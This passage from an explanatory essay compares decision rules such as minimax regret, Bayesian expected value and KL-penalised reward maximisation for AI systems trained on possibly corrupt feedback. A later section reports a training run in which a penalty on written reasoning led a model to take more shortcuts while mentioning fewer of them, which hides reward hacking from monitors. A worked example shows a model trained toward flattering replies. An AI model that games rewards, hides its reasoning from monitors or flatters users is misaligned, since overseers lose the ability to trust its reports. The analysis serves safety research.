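Savage thought minimax regret suited groups without a common prior, because it limits what any member has to give up. Manski makes a related point about public policy, where people often disagree about conclusions that rest on strong assumptions but can widely agree on those that rest on weak ones. He calls contradictory predictions from different assumptions "dueling certitudes". Two engineers disagree in this way if one insists that the chance of corruption is 0.1 and the other insists that it is 0.6, though both might accept that it lies somewhere between those figures.

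The table shows how much each action falls short of the best one, by the estimate of the engineer concerned.

| Engineer's estimate of the chance of corruption | Follow the feedback | Hedge | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0 |

If only the engineers at 0.1 and 0.6 are in the group, neither loses more than 0.6 units by following the feedback, so the group follows it. If the engineer at 0.95 joins, the group hedges instead, which limits anyone's loss to 2.4 units. The group would also hedge if 99 engineers were at 0.1 and only one was at 0.95. Each of the 99 would then give up 2.4 units, by their own estimate, to save one colleague 2.7. If the group averaged the hundred estimates instead, it would get about 0.11 and follow the feedback.

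Minimax regret gives a lone dissenter as much influence as everyone else combined. This makes sense if every member of the group can veto the decision, as when several governments must all approve a system. It is much less attractive if one dissenter in a hundred can make the outcome worse for the rest. Members then also have a strong incentive to argue about who belongs to the group.

### Guarantees that a regulator can check

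A regulator could race the boat many times in a simulator, with an honest score in half the races and a corrupt one in the other half. If the boat averages 7 units in one half and 3 in the other, the regulator has confirmed a guarantee of at least 3 units on average in either state, without needing to know what the designers believe. The same test can't confirm a claim that the boat is worth 6.6 units, because that figure also depends on the designers' prior of 0.1.

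This advantage comes mainly from reporting each state separately. Designers who maximise expected value could publish the 7 and the 3 too, and a regulator who put the chance of corruption at 0.4 could work out that the boat was worth 5.4 units.

The assumptions behind a guarantee can be as hard to check as a prior. Quantilisation keeps long-run regret to about 0.06 per step if no more than 0.1 percent of states are corrupt. To be 95 percent confident that this limit holds, a regulator would need to inspect about 3,000 randomly chosen states and find none corrupt. A Bayesian could use the same inspections to support a low prior on corruption.

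Developers also have reasons to overstate what they know. Manski describes a "lure of incredible certitude", where scientists and the public reward strong, simple conclusions, which tempts researchers to make assumptions they can't defend. A developer eager to release a system could choose a conveniently low prior probability that its feedback is corrupt, or a conveniently narrow set of priors. Requiring evidence for either choice would do more to prevent this than requiring a particular decision rule.

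Somebody also has to decide the payoffs. Manski cites the economist Paul Samuelson's view that society, rather than the economist, is responsible for defining social welfare. If regulators applied this view to the boat, they would decide how bad a ruined race is, and the developers would supply evidence about how often scores fail.

### Remote possibilities and forgone benefits

A worst-case rule gives full weight to every listed state, however unlikely. An unlikely shipwreck can turn a cautious agent away from its feedback, but under minimax regret an unlikely large payoff can have the opposite effect. Suppose the list includes a one-in-a-billion state where following the feedback earns 1,000 units, while hedging earns 7 and the default earns 4. The largest regret from hedging jumps from 3 to 993, while the largest regret from following stays at 4. Minimax regret therefore chooses following,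 and the boat circles in the lagoon. The same state adds only about a millionth of a unit to the expected value of following.

Designers can avoid this by leaving the state off the list, but then they are judging its probability after all. They can only ignore the state or count it in full, whereas a prior can give it a small weight. If they leave out a state that turns out to be true, their guarantee doesn't cover it.

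The loss from caution also grows with use. If the true chance of corruption is 0.01, hedging loses about 2.9 units per race on average, or 2.9 million over a million races. If each unit were a patient treated, this would be a serious harm, even though nobody would report it as an accident.

### Searching for the least favourable prior

Designers who choose minimax regret still have to find the policy that achieves it. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied this problem in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*. They treat it as a game in which the agent chooses a policy π and an opponent, called nature, chooses a prior β over decision processes μ. Neither sees the other's choice. The agent tries to minimise, and nature to maximise, the Bayesian regret:

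L(π, β) = Σ β(μ) × (regret of π in process μ)

Nature's best choice is the least favourable prior. With a finite list of processes, finitely many states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed number of steps, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the order of play doesn't matter:

max over β of min over π of L(π, β) = min over π of max over β of L(π, β)

The game also gives the ordinary minimax-regret policy. For a fixed policy, L is an average of regrets, so nature can maximize it by putting all the weight on the process with the largest regret.

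If regret were measured against someone who knows the prior but not the process, it would matter whether the agent or nature moved first. An agent that could respond to nature's prior would have no regret, but one that had to choose first usually would have some.

One of their algorithms, a cutting-plane method, narrows down the least favourable prior. In the payoff table, it might start with a 0.4 chance of corruption. The best response is then to follow the feedback. The expected regret of following rises with the chance of corruption, so the least favourable prior can't be below 0.4. The method next tries 0.7, the middle of the remaining range, where the best response is to hedge. Hedging's expected regret falls as corruption becomes more likely, so the method rules out everything above 0.7. It then tries 0.55, and closes in on 0.5.

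Kleine Buening and colleagues stress that a best response to the prior need not be the minimax policy, so finding the prior is not enough. At a prior of 0.5, for example, following the feedback is a best response, but an agent that always follows it still risks a regret of 4.

With more processes, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining priors, by volume, with high probability, so less than a millionth would remain after 35 cuts. But each cut requires finding the best policy for the prior being tried, and the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the length of the task. The experiments that used exact best responses had tasks only five steps long.

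For longer tasks, the researchers used gradient descent-ascent, which alternately adjusts the policy to reduce regret and the prior to increase it. For a finite list of processes, this method is guaranteed only to get close to a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best policy overall. For long tasks, the bound on the number of iterations grows with the tenth power of the task's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by about 1,000.

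In tests with 16 processes, the minimax policy had a much lower worst-case regret than the best response to a uniform prior. In another test, with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, the researchers allowed infinitely many processes and could only approximate the minimax policy. The approximation was the most robust of three policies across six priors. The least favourable prior varied with the problem, so designers can't use one standard cautious prior everywhere. For a bandit with two arms and rewards that lose 10 percent of their value at each step, it was roughly Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm. This prior changed with more arms or more weight on later rewards.

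The theory assumes that the agent knows the reward function and is unsure only about how the environment responds to its actions. To cover corrupt feedback, designers would have to treat the true reward as a hidden part of the environment, which would make the best responses even harder to compute.

Other methods make the search more practical for some problems. ACCEL, from the maze experiments, searches for high-regret situations during training, but it can fail when its regret estimates are poor. Liu and colleagues' formula gives the worst reward function directly, so their program only has to search for a policy. The program must still estimate how much the new policy's behavior differs from the reference policy's. The bound on the error in that estimate shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

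### Staying near a reference policy

Developers commonly train a language model to maximise the score from a reward model while penalizing it for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually an earlier version of the same model. Murphy's overview includes this penalty among the methods for training language models. With r for the reward model's score and KL for the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new policy from the reference policy, the objective is to maximise

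E_new[r] − β × KL

where β now sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective is a form of maxmin expected utility. For any new policy, it equals

min over R of E_new[R], subject to E_ref[e^((r − R)/β)] ≤ 1

where R is a possible true reward. The condition lets the reward model overrate some responses, but large errors must be rare in what the reference policy produces. If the reference policy gives a response with probability p, the reward model can overrate it by at most β ln(1/p).

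To see why the two are equal, let w be the probability of a response under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The reward R = r − β ln w meets the condition, because w averages 1 under the reference policy. Its average under the new policy is E_new[r] − β × KL. No other allowed reward has a lower average, since by Jensen's inequality

E_new[(r − R)/β − ln w] ≤ ln E_ref[e^((r − R)/β)] ≤ 0

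and rearranging this gives E_new[R] ≥ E_new[r] − β × KL.

Suppose 10 percent of the reference policy's replies are flattering. The reward model scores flattering replies 1 and plain replies 0, and β is 0.5. Under the best policy for the objective, 45 percent of replies are flattering, and the guaranteed average true reward is about 0.25.

| True worth of a flattering reply | True worth of a plain reply | Within the assumed set? | Reference policy | Trained policy |
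|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 0 | No | −0.10 | −0.45 |

In the last row, the reward model overrates flattery by 2 units, more than the 1.15 that the set allows, so the guarantee doesn't apply. More surprisingly, the trained policy in the middle row earns more than its guaranteed 0.25 but much less than the reference policy, even though the true reward is in the set. Liu and colleagues exclude such a reward from their set by assuming that the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated under the reference policy.

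The penalty is therefore a robust rule if the designers have reason to believe that the reward model's errors fit the condition and they want a floor on true reward. If they just try several values of β and keep the one that seems to work, it is a heuristic with the form of a robust rule. Methods based on correlation have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues write that nobody has a principled way to choose the correlation r, and that ORPO's designers selected it using the true reward, which isn't available in practice.

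Developers can also improve the reward model. In Liu and colleagues' language-model test, an ensemble of reward models yielded only slightly more true reward than the reference policy and a lower worst-case reward than Max-Min. They suggest using such methods to build a better proxy, then training on it with Max-Min.

### When the training signal is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the training program uses the reward its designers intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanies Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts was misapplied to a language model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the evidence comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

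During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

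If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a modest improvement, even though the problem had become worse.

Similar mistakes have reached production models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), to the reward function in about 8 percent of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so it is a real example of several systems sharing a fault. A separate, earlier error affected less than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6. These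 incidents make the models' reasoning less reliable evidence of what they intend, but don't show that the models took more shortcuts. One of the Redwood researchers guesses that the errors aren't the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's.

Redwood Research thinks that checking 100 random samples of the reward function's input would probably have caught the larger error, if the person checking knew what to look for. If 8 percent of samples are faulty, there is about a 0.02 percent chance that 100 random ones are all clean. The same check would have had at most a 1 percent chance of catching the smaller error.

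It also suggests changing a model's written reasoning, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the reward changes. Designers can run this test without knowing any answer's true reward, because they know that the reasoning shouldn't affect the reward. Changing the decision rule would not have had the same effect, because a worst-case agent would have been protected only if somebody had already listed this kind of fault among the possibilities.

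### Conditions that favour each rule

The right amount of caution depends on the stakes. In the payoff table, following corrupt feedback earns nothing. The next table shows what happens if it causes a loss instead. The last column shows how many randomly chosen cases designers would have to inspect without finding a fault to be 95 percent confident that following is better than hedging.

| Value of following corrupt feedback | Chance of corruption at which hedging becomes better | Clean inspections needed |
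|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 |
| −24 | 10% | 29 |
| −294 | 1% | 299 |
| −2,994 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

Bayesian expected value is easiest to defend when designers have enough inspections to determine which side of the threshold they are on. At low stakes, a few inspections are enough, and a worst-case rule would give up value for little reason. At very high stakes, few designers will have enough evidence, and small errors in the prior can change the decision.

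Mistakes also matter less if the designers can reverse them. OpenAI writes that test conditions never perfectly match real use, so developers should combine testing before release with limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause or roll back a system. Suppose the boat will run 100 races, and after ten its owners will learn whether its feedback is corrupt and can switch to the best action for the remaining 90. The boat then loses 40 units instead of 400 if it starts by following corrupt feedback, and 30 instead of 300 if it starts by hedging when the feedback is honest. The Bayesian's threshold is still 50 percent, but the choice of rule matters only a tenth as much, provided that a bad race doesn't sink the boat before the owners can switch.

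Timely rollback requires a check that works. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Developers typically use one advanced AI agent to review the actions and written reasoning of another, so a fault that keeps shortcuts out of the written reasoning also weakens the check. A Bayesian can make good use of a monitor with known error rates. If nobody knows the error rates, Gamma-minimax is safer than updating every prior in a set, because the designers can commit to a plan that ignores the monitor. Updating every prior makes more sense if an opponent can tamper with the feedback after seeing the monitor's report.

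Minimax regret is most useful when designers have almost no evidence about how often feedback fails, can agree on a short list of possibilities, and care about missed benefits as well as losses. If they can defend a range of probabilities but not a single figure, maxmin expected utility lets them use that range. If the operators know the worst result they could survive, they can set it as a floor and maximise expected value subject to it, as Hodges and Lehmann proposed.

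The best rule for a system may change as its designers learn more. If following corrupt feedback would lose 24 units, they could start by hedging and switch to following after 29 clean inspections. If they found one fault, they would need 46 inspections in total to reach the same confidence.
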